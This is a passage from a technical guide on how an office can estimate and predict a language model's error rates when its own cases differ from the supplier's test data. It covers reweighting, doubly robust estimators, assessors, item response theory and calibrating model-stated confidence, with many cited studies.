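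Their tool is the *selection diagram*. Ordinary arrows run from causes to effects. An extra node, S, has an arrow to each variable whose distribution or dependence on other variables differs between the two populations. *Transporting*, a tutorial by Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) on carrying treatment effects to new populations, stresses that arrows from S mark differences, not causes. An arrow into S means that the way researchers sampled cases created the difference, according to *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology*.

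*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the rule for treatment effects: adjustment works if the measured variables block every open path from S to the outcome. The same reasoning applies to an error rate:

| How the office differs from the supplier's test | Path in the diagram | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| More free-text letters | S → type of letter → error | Weight by type |
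| Fainter scans | S → scan quality → error | Weight by scan quality, if both sides recorded it |
| Different postcodes | S → postcode, with no path to error | Ignore the difference |
| A separate team for housing appeals | S → right destination → error | Grade some local letters, because features of the letters cannot block this path |

Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that adjusting for unnecessary features can make the estimate less precise. Adjusting for some features can also bias it. Suppose clerks at the office and at the supplier's test site both escalate difficult letters to a manager, but the office's clerks escalate only the very worst. An escalated letter at the office is then harder than one at the test site. If the office weighted by escalation, it would treat the two as equivalent and get the wrong estimate, even if the letters at both sites were equally difficult overall.

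The two sides also have to record a feature in the same way. When Webster-Clark and colleagues matched a breast cancer trial with a national cancer registry, results for HER2, a protein that affects treatment, were missing for 53% of trial patients and 10% of registry patients. They had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category, which made the records comparable but less informative.

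A more serious error is to mistake a difference in how cases are recorded for a difference in the cases themselves. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a diagram of two populations with the same age distribution but a different relationship between age and another variable that researchers measure. If they reweighted by that variable as a stand-in for age, they would be correcting for an age difference that did not exist.

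Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the damage with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated a fall in subscribers' activity, a database fault that recorded a random half of subscribers as inactive, and both together. They then estimated the model's F1 score with and without weighting. The average error in the estimate was:

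| What changed | Without adjustment | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault recorded active subscribers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Weighting almost eliminated the error when subscribers had really changed, but it made the estimate worse whenever the database was faulty. A method that assumed a recording problem had an average error of 0.05 when the database was faulty and 0.41 when subscribers had really changed. So the office should find out why its letters look different before choosing a correction. If a software update stopped recording form numbers, so that every form looked like a free-text letter, weighting would put the model's error rate at 12%, although the letters had not changed and the true rate was still 8%.

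Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* that people who build clinical models rarely use causal methods like these, perhaps because they do not know about them. Their search of the literature up to August 2023 found only 18 papers on developing clinical models that would keep their performance in new populations.

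### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting fails if the weights are wrong. The office could instead build a model of the errors: use the supplier's results to predict the chance of error from a letter's features, apply the predictions to its own letters, and take the average. That fails if the predictions are wrong. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two approaches:

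estimate = average predicted error on the office's letters + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) on the supplier's letters

Suppose the office correctly predicts a 2% error rate on forms but wrongly predicts 9% on free-text letters. The average prediction for its own letters is 6.2%. On the supplier's free-text letters, the actual error rate is 3 points higher than predicted. Those letters make up 20% of the test and have a weight of 3, so the correction is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8 points. Adding this to 6.2% gives 8%, the correct error rate.

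Suppose the predictions are right but the office forgets the weights and counts every letter once. The average prediction is 8%, and the actual errors match the predictions for each type of letter, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. The method is *doubly robust* because, with enough data, it needs only good weights or good predictions, not both. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 6.2% + 0.2 × 3 = 6.8%.

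Morrison and colleagues tested this in simulations. The unadjusted estimate of the model's Brier score was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was biased only when both of its parts were wrong. Its bias was about 1% with flexible statistical models for both parts.

They also applied it to a model that predicts whether someone will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The graded data came from a large American screening trial, whose participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse than the people eligible for screening nationally. A national health survey included 189 eligible people but did not follow them to see who developed cancer. The doubly robust estimate of the Brier score for the national population was 0.049, and weighting alone gave 0.052. Both were substantially higher, and therefore worse, than the unadjusted estimate from the trial.

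Nobody knows the true national figure, so Morrison and colleagues also split the trial into two artificial populations with known outcomes. The adjusted estimates were close to those known outcomes. But they built the test to satisfy the same-outcomes condition, so it could not show whether the condition holds nationally.

### When the supplier graded only some answers

The supplier's own results may be incomplete. A bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them, and a hospital only learns a test result if a doctor orders the test. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

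Suppose half of the supplier's 200 free-text letters were typed, with 8 errors, and half were handwritten, with 16. The supplier graded all the typed letters but only 25 of the handwritten ones, in which it found 4 errors. Its published error rate on free-text letters would be 12/125, or 9.6%, instead of 12%. To correct this, the office can count each graded handwritten letter four times, which gives 8 + 16 = 24 errors in 200 letters. It can then apply the usual weight of 3 for its own mix.

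Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, develop a doubly robust method that makes both corrections at once. They assume the same-outcomes condition and sufficient overlap. They also assume that every kind of source case had some chance of being graded, and that the graded cases of each kind are like the ungraded ones. This last assumption would fail if the supplier had picked the 25 most legible handwritten letters to grade.

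They tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and made outcomes less likely to be recorded for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. However, its typical total error was about the same as that of simpler methods at two of them. At one, the simpler method corrected only for differences between patients, and at the other, only for missing outcomes. At the third hospital, the uncertainty was too great to say which method was best.

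The second experiment used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the tests. For a blood marker of heart failure, the unadjusted estimate of the model's error was much lower than the fully corrected one at two of the three hospitals. For troponin and creatine kinase, two markers of muscle damage, the estimates changed less from hospital to hospital. Because the missing results are unknown, this experiment shows that the choice of correction can matter but not which estimate is right. In further simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded, or when the same kinds of patient had different outcomes in the new population.

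### Measuring how far two populations differ

One way to check overlap is to use a *membership model*, which predicts the population a case came from. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* and credit a 2015 framework by Debray and colleagues with the idea of measuring how closely two sets of patients are related. The membership model's c-statistic is 0.5 if the populations look identical and 1 if they are completely separate. A model given only the type of letter would score 0.70 at distinguishing the supplier's letters from the office's.

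The c-statistic can be high even when the differences between the two sets of letters have no effect on errors. Postcodes, for example, might let the membership model separate the sets perfectly if they were included as inputs. But a c-statistic near 0.5 does not prove that delegation is safe, because the membership model uses no outcome data and cannot detect a local rule about housing appeals.

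Azizmalayeri and colleagues use similarity to explain why a model did worse at a new hospital. They studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They built a model of 30-day mortality on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each hospital was the test site once. At four of the five hospitals, the Brier score was worse than on patients held back from the original group. They then weighted the new patients to resemble the original ones. The gap shrank or disappeared at three hospitals but remained larger at the fourth, Hospital 5. Differences between the patients can therefore explain most of the gap at the three hospitals. At Hospital 5, either the model was weaker than it first appeared or the same kinds of patient had different outcomes.

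An *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them, was used to find unusual patients. It reconstructs unfamiliar records poorly, so a large reconstruction error marks a patient as unlike those it was trained on. Brier scores were markedly worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. This may overstate the prediction model's weakness, because Brier scores also tend to get worse when deaths are more common, even if the predictions are just as good.

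Matching requires graded outcomes at the new site, so the office cannot use it on its own letters. But it could ask for results from another council that has graded the same model's work. If that council had equal numbers of forms and free-text letters and an error rate of 7%, reweighting its results to the supplier's mix should give a rate of about 4%. If the rate stayed well above 4%, the same-outcomes condition would have failed there, and the office would have good reason to doubt that it holds for its own letters.

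### Which features describe a text well enough?

Everything so far depends on having the right features. A hospital can list a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a letter difficult. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) identifies two ways to miss an important feature. It may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or it may be in the text but get lost when software converts the text into numbers for analysis.

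They tested GPT-4.1 on competition maths problems that it had probably seen in training and on two altered sets, one with superficial changes, such as different numbers, and one that required different reasoning. They used a doubly robust method to estimate the model's performance on the altered problems from its performance on the originals, then compared the estimates with the true results. The estimates were too high for both sets, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

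Several older text-analysis models showed almost perfect overlap between the original problems and those that needed different reasoning, but GPT-4.1 itself detected a large difference. So when a membership test shows that two populations overlap, the features may just be too crude to show how they differ.

Lin and colleagues propose reporting a worst case as well. In simplified form:

worst-case error rate = adjusted estimate + *k* × σ × ν

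Here σ measures how much the actual errors vary around the predictions (about 0.19 for the office), and ν is the square root of the average squared weight (about 1.41). The number *k* is the strength of whatever the analysis left out. Nobody can observe *k* directly, but the office can compare *k* with the strength of a feature it knows about. If the office had ignored letter type and used the raw 4%, *k* would have had to be about 0.20 for the formula to reach 8%. A hidden feature half as strong, with a *k* of 0.10, could raise the true error rate from 8% to 10.7%.

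This shows the office how strong such a feature would have to be to change a decision, but not whether one exists. The adjusted estimate for all letters is already above 5%, so the worst case would not change that decision. A decision based on an estimate of 4.5% would be much easier to overturn.

### Using models to estimate their own errors

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that two ways of estimating accuracy without graded answers can fail when the population changes. The office could average a model's confidence scores on its own letters, but confidence may no longer track accuracy. It could also measure how often several models agree, but agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. For example, models without information about the office's housing rule may all choose the same wrong team.

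A safer approach is to correct a model's judgments with human grades from elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference makes this kind of correction when the graded cases are a random sample of local ones, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends it to covariate shift. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) address a harder case, in which the raters also differ from the intended users and some drop out. They ask a language model to rate each answer as a person of a given age, race or education would. They use these ratings to help predict human ratings, then correct the predictions with weighted human ratings from the source population. To calculate weights for text, they reduce each prompt and answer to 15 numbers.

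They tested the method on two sets of conversations. It should have produced intervals that contained the true average rating 95% of the time:

| Method | Helpfulness ratings | Harmfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, learning the weights directly | 93% | 86% |
| Doubly robust, calculating the weights from separate estimates | 82% | 32% |
| Best method without a correction for different populations | 66% | 40% |

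A doubly robust formula was not enough on its own. On the harmfulness ratings, the version that calculated its weights from separate estimates did worse than the best method with no correction. Even the best version's intervals missed the true value 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The tests were also partly artificial. GPT-5 supplied the "human" helpfulness ratings, and for the main results the researchers created the model's ratings by adding controlled errors to those. The best version's intervals were reliable on both sets when the two kinds of rating correlated at 0.65 or higher. When the researchers had real models rate harmfulness, the correlation was only 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini.

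Ranking populations is an easier task than estimating an exact error rate. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, gave language models examples of another model's right and wrong answers, then asked them to predict which of its answers in other domains were wrong. They ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors and compared this with the true ranking. One dataset contained tweets from 15 American cities, which the original model had classified as offensive or not. The other contained reviews of 15 kinds of product, which it had classified as positive, neutral or negative. The average rank correlations were:

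| Model predicting the errors | Tweets by city | Reviews by product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.31 | −0.14 |

Part of the explanation is that accuracy varied more between cities than between products, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 1.5 points. When the true accuracies are close together, a small estimation error can reverse their order. Artificially widening the differences raised the correlation from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The predictions also have to match the original model's mistakes, and the user cannot check this without some graded cases. These results come from small or older models on only two classification tasks, so a current model might well do better.

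A ranking cannot show which types of letter meet the 5% threshold, but it could help the office decide what to grade first. If an experienced clerk had one afternoon free, they could start with the forms that a second model ranked as most error-prone. Any errors the clerk found would show which forms to keep checking, but not the error rate for forms in general.

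## Predicting success on a task before the model attempts it

The benefits office checks all its free-text letters because the model missorts 12% of them, but some letters are surely easier to sort than others. Suppose the error rate were only 3% for a third of the 2,400 letters that arrive each month. Delegating those 800 letters would save 2,400 a month in checking costs and add about 1,440 in error costs, a net gain of 960. The office would need to recognise the easier letters, ideally before the model runs.

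It could use four kinds of predictor:

| Predictor | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor | Graded results from the same model on earlier cases | The chance of success on one case |
| A forecast from a description | A written account of the task | The average score on the task |
| The model's own forecast | Access to the model | Success on one case, or skill at a whole task |
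| The user's intuition | Some experience of the model | Either, informally |

Any of these predictors may do well on familiar cases, but success is harder to predict on kinds of tasks that are new to them.

### Assessors trained on past results

An assessor learns from earlier cases, using some features of each case and whether the model succeeded. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an early assessor for language models. They used 119 data-tidying tasks, such as putting dates into a standard format, and described each example by simple features, such as whether it contained a dot or began with a digit. A set of 100 decision trees used these features to predict whether GPT-3 would produce exactly the right output. The assessor's AUROC was 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 for GPT-3's own confidence after answering.

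The researchers then skipped every example to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 5,114 failures, or 46% of all failures, and lost only 226 correct answers. It would have saved about a fifth of the computing, but 31% of the remaining answers were still wrong, so GPT-3 would still not have been safe to delegate to. The office needs to find letters with at least a 95% chance of success, and an assessor that can identify very likely failures may not be able to do that. The assessor's probabilities were also somewhat too low for the skipped examples, about 4% of which would have succeeded.

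The test examples came from the same collection of tasks as the training examples, and a feature like "begins with a digit" would reveal little about an appeal letter. More generally, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that the weights an assessor learns depend on the mix of tasks in its training data. If most of the office's handwritten letters were also long, an assessor might learn to predict errors from length when handwriting causes them, and then wrongly reject long typed letters.

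### Rating what a question demands

One remedy is to describe cases by features that mean the same thing for every task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more on one demand. The demands include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A 19th rating records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and collected 15 models' answers to those questions.

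A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In the researchers' illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure and can explain why, since the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. But the office needs the model to succeed 95% of the time, not half, so it could delegate only letters that demand much less than the model's ability.

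To predict success on single questions, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the 19 ratings. They compared it with two assessors that worked from the question's text. One was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained further for this purpose. The other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

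| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text, read by Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage over Llama on familiar tasks, but they held up better on new ones. Word embeddings failed to predict success on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, their AUROC was 0.40, so they tended to rank questions it answered correctly below those it got wrong. Training on the ratings took four seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours for Llama, although a language model first has to rate every question.

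The results were weaker for models that reason before answering. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That problem will be worse for today's models unless somebody adds harder questions.

Calibration also worsened on new benchmarks, where predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. That error is small for many purposes but large for an office with a 5% threshold. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

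### Estimating abilities from a few questions

Rubrics are not the only way to measure difficulty. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people, infers it from who gets each question right. In a common version:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model succeeds 88% of the time when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2, and about 95% of the time when the margin is 3.

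Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, extended this formula to several abilities. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions, used most of the models to estimate the questions' difficulties, and treated the rest as new. Their method picks each question for a new model based on its answers so far. In the simple formula, the information a question provides is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer, so a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of getting right.

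After 16 questions, the method predicted a new model's average scores on 112 other tasks with a mean error of less than 7 points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6. When the method favoured questions that were short as well as informative, it needed 22,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text instead of 141,000 to get the error below 7 points.

Those 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, but the method already had other models' results on them. No such results exist for the office's letters. An average error of 7 points is also larger than the office's 5% threshold. The method would suit a buyer who wants to narrow a long list of models before testing two or three properly.

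### Forecasting a score from a written description

If nobody has results from any model on a task, a description of the task may still help predict success. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model described the task, the data and the test conditions, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Other models then guessed the score from the description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

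The best forecaster, GPT-5, made rough predictions, with an average error of about 15 points. Always guessing the overall average would have given an error of 21 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 23 points on results from 2025. GPT-5 did as well on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended, so it was probably not just relying on memorized results. Its error was nearly the same on newly introduced datasets (15.1 points) as on established ones (14.7 points).

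Ranking tasks was easier. Given two parts of the same benchmark, tested in the same way, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher score much more often than chance, especially when the gap was large. To decide where to start, the office could describe sorting letters, summarising them and drafting replies, and ask a model which of these the system is likely to do best. But the office can't decide whether to delegate based on a forecast of 92% accuracy that could easily be 15 points off.

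### Asking the model whether it will succeed

A model could also forecast its own success. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it on, and found that models without this training nearly always chose to solve it. Two small Qwen models chose to attempt all 722 problems in a Python programming test, although their single attempts succeeded only 56% and 68% of the time. Changing the prompt did not make the choices reliable.

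The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its choice matched its earlier record on the question. They measured the choices with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for solving and passing on, so a model that always attempts the problem scores badly. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the same subject | Trained on another subject |
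|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 (science) |
| Science | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 (maths) |
| Programming | 0.41 | – | 0.57 (maths), 0.63 (science) |

The training carried over to new subjects, sometimes with little loss. On programming problems, the models' choices matched their own success more closely than an unrelated model's success, so they had learned something about their own abilities as well as which problems are hard for everyone.

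Even so, the science-trained version attempted 89% of the programming problems, although a single attempt succeeded only 68% of the time. Even with a perfect choice of which problems to attempt, about a quarter of its answers would have been wrong. The macro F1 of 0.63 greatly understates how serious this problem is for delegation.

A forecast can also be right on average but wrong about individual questions. Yang and colleagues trained another version to imitate explanations from a stronger model. It chose to attempt 82.4% of maths problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or skip a problem were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

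Such training requires access to the model's weights, which a commercial supplier may not give. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative that works with any model. The researchers asked 11 models to predict whether a language model acting as judge would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Large models, particularly those that reason before answering, often predicted fairly well, but small ones typically did no better than guessing. The researchers then gave each model a *report card* showing its most common grade on each of five sets of questions. This improved the predictions of most of the small models, sometimes greatly.

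Fine-tuning the small models on their past grades also worked, but unevenly. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B's predictions by 52 points on average, while the predictions of the smallest model, MobileLLM 0.9B, got 2 points less accurate.

Some of these gains may be less useful than they look. If a small model fails nearly every competition maths problem, it can predict "bad" every time and almost always be right, without identifying the few problems it would solve. The office already has the same information in its error rates for forms and free-text letters. The test questions also came from the same five sets as the report cards, so the gains were not tested on new kinds of question.

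Both studies covered single questions and answers. An agent changing an address would have to predict whether it will follow its own plan and how the records system will respond, which is different and probably harder.

### Asking the model to rate its skill at a whole task

Suppose the office wants the model to estimate each claimant's chance of appealing, using the claimant's record and no past examples. Researchers call this *zero-shot probabilistic prediction*. The office won't know for months who appeals, so it wants an earlier sign of whether the model estimates these chances well.

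Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for such signs in 31 data tables on subjects such as income, health and flight delays. They turned each row into text and asked four models, including GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, for the probability of an outcome. They also hid other columns and asked the models to predict those, which brought the total to 316 tasks.

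GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC on the original tasks was 0.72, but scores on individual tasks ranged from above 0.9 to worse than chance. Differences between tasks on the same table accounted for 81% of the variance, and differences between tables for the rest. A model could therefore predict well which claimants will appeal but be useless at predicting, from the same records, which will miss an appointment.

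Part of the reason is that some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. When the researchers adjusted for this by dividing each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on the real outcomes, differences between tables accounted for 53% of the variance. So the language model did perform better on some subjects than others. But the office needs to know how often the model is right, and its success on other questions about the same records is a poor guide to that.

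The researchers then compared several ways to predict success without knowing any outcomes:

| Sign | How well it predicted the model's AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task | Hardly at all for the three smaller models, somewhat for GPT-4o |
| The model's success at predicting other columns of the same table | Poorly for all four models |
| How widely the model's probabilities varied from row to row | Best for all four, explaining 61% of the variation for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B |

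They asked for the skill rating in three ways: as a predicted AUROC, a score from 1 to 5, and a number between 0 and 1. Even for GPT-4o, all three worked less well than looking at the spread of its answers.

Spread is informative because these models often fail by giving nearly everyone the same probability. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities can't be much above 0.5, a level it reaches only if half are 0 and half are 1. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation was at least 0.4, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks. There were clear exceptions, since a model's probabilities can be extreme and wrong. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, but still want the model tested on graded cases before any important use.

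The answers on individual rows were badly calibrated. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities typically missed the observed rates by about 24 points, and on many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. But probabilities near 0 or 1 were still right more often than those in the middle, so they could help decide when to abstain. The AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones ranged from around 0.4 to nearly 0.9 across tasks, and it was highest on tasks the model was already good at. The office should therefore confirm that the model can predict appeals at all before using its extreme probabilities to choose which cases to accept.

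The four models are old and may have been trained on some of these public tables. The signs might work differently on private records.

### Why people misjudge models

Many users try a model on a few things and generalise from the results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks.

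For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. In a statistical model of the responses, the chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If the AI model failed an easy question, people also tended to doubt it on a hard one, but success on the easy question made little difference.

People who can do advanced work can usually do the basic work too, so it is sensible to infer the second ability from the first. The same inference goes wrong with a model whose strengths follow a different order. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users give the first model only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They see the second model do multivariable calculus and give it all their maths. If the three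 kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong. Its users get more errors than the first model's users, even though it is at least as good on every question.

Real models made similar mistakes. Llama 2 70B answered a question about consumer spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle, then failed on an almost identical one. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

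The researchers used their statistical model of people's beliefs to score eight language models on how well those beliefs matched the models' real successes and failures. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57, for a user who delegates at 50% confidence, but the worst, 0.379, for one who requires 99%. The much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best score at 99%, 0.392. This reversal is small and rests on simulated beliefs about 500 pairs of questions. At the office's 95%, all eight scores fell between 0.384 and 0.393, so none of the models was much easier to judge than the others. These models are long out of date, and people's expectations may have changed with experience.

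Expertise may not help much either. Park and colleagues asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to forecast 20 scores each from written descriptions. The students were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the mean, and GPT-5 was more accurate. The sample is very small, but the result gives no reason to trust a manager's intuition more than a trial of the model.

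### What to try first, and how to test it

The office should start with the simplest assessor, which it already has: a list of error rates by type of letter. A more complex assessor is worth keeping only if it predicts errors better than the list does on letters it was not trained on.

The 240 free-text letters in the office's test contained 29 errors, too few to learn much from. Grading another 1,000 would cost 3,000, or about three months of the hoped-for gain. But clerks already sort every free-text letter by hand. The office can have the model sort the same letters, without acting on its answers, and compare them with the clerks' answers. Each comparison gives the assessor a result to learn from at little extra cost. Some of those results will be wrong because clerks make mistakes too, so the office should save its careful double grading for the final test.

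The assessor then needs a short list of features available before the model runs, such as length, scan quality, handwriting and the number of matters raised. A language model can add a few demand ratings. GPT-4o does this in *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose small sets of test questions. A few may be enough, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 ratings predicted almost as well as all 19.

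Testing the other predictors on the same letters takes little extra work. Before anyone sees the model's answers, a clerk can mark the letters they expect it to get wrong, and the office can prompt the model to flag the ones it would pass on. The office can then compare all the predictions on letters that arrived after the assessor's training data ended. It should compare them on free-text letters only, because any predictor can score well on a mixed set just by rating forms as easier.

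Even if the chosen predictor has a high AUROC, the office has to count the errors among new letters the predictor would accept before deciding whether to delegate them. If the predictor accepts a third of the free-text letters, 400 accepted letters will arrive in about two weeks. The strict test the office used for forms would allow up to 12 errors in those 400. A group with a true error rate of 3% would pass only about 58% of the time, so the office may need a larger sample to confirm that it can delegate these letters.

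The office should also train the assessor once with a recognisable kind of letter left out, such as housing appeals, and test how well it predicts the model's errors on those letters. If the predictions are poor, the office has to send unfamiliar kinds of letter to a clerk, however confident the assessor is, until the office has graded enough of them.

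## Using and correcting the confidence attached to an answer

Once the model has sorted a letter, the office can use the answer itself as evidence of whether the model got it right. Suppose the model also states how confident it is. On free-text letters it states 95% on average but is right only 88% of the time. It therefore makes 12 errors per hundred letters where its scores imply 5, or 2.4 times as many. A few hundred graded letters are enough to correct the average. Picking out letters to delegate also requires a score that ranks them well, and this depends on how the office obtains the score:

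| Source of the score | How to obtain it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer | A supplier that reveals them |
| Agreement | Run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer | Several times the running cost |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | Ordinary access |
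| Second pass | Show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct | One more short request, and preferably token probabilities |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal states | The model's weights and some graded answers |

### Reading probabilities or asking for a number

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. If it gave "appeals" 0.55 and "records" 0.40 when sorting a letter, the choice was close. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a score based on the first token of the answer, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score's AUROC averaged 0.875 on one set of factual questions, compared with 0.70 for the confidence the same models stated when asked.

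Token probabilities may be less useful for models that reason before answering. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-14B, on trivia questions. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the model's stated confidence. A likely reason is that the model has already reached an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens have a high probability whether it is right or wrong.

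Commercial suppliers often restrict access to token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a percentage confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

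The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibrated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its percentages helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and those are probably easier to recognise than letters the model has misread.

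Some models also use very few of the available percentages, and a threshold can't separate answers that share a score. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and 80.7% of the usable ratings were the maximum.

Stated probabilities can also be far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then removed unsuitable problems, which left 87. The model's forecasts, made before it attempted the problems, averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%),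 and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

The model chose only problems with high forecasts, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because selecting high forecasts tends to select those that are too high. Nine successes are also too few to measure precisely how well the forecasts rank the problems. A mathematician could still reasonably use these forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the number of proofs.

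### Agreement between repeated answers

The office could instead run the model several times on each letter and trust answers that recur, but a recurring answer can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which a model answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

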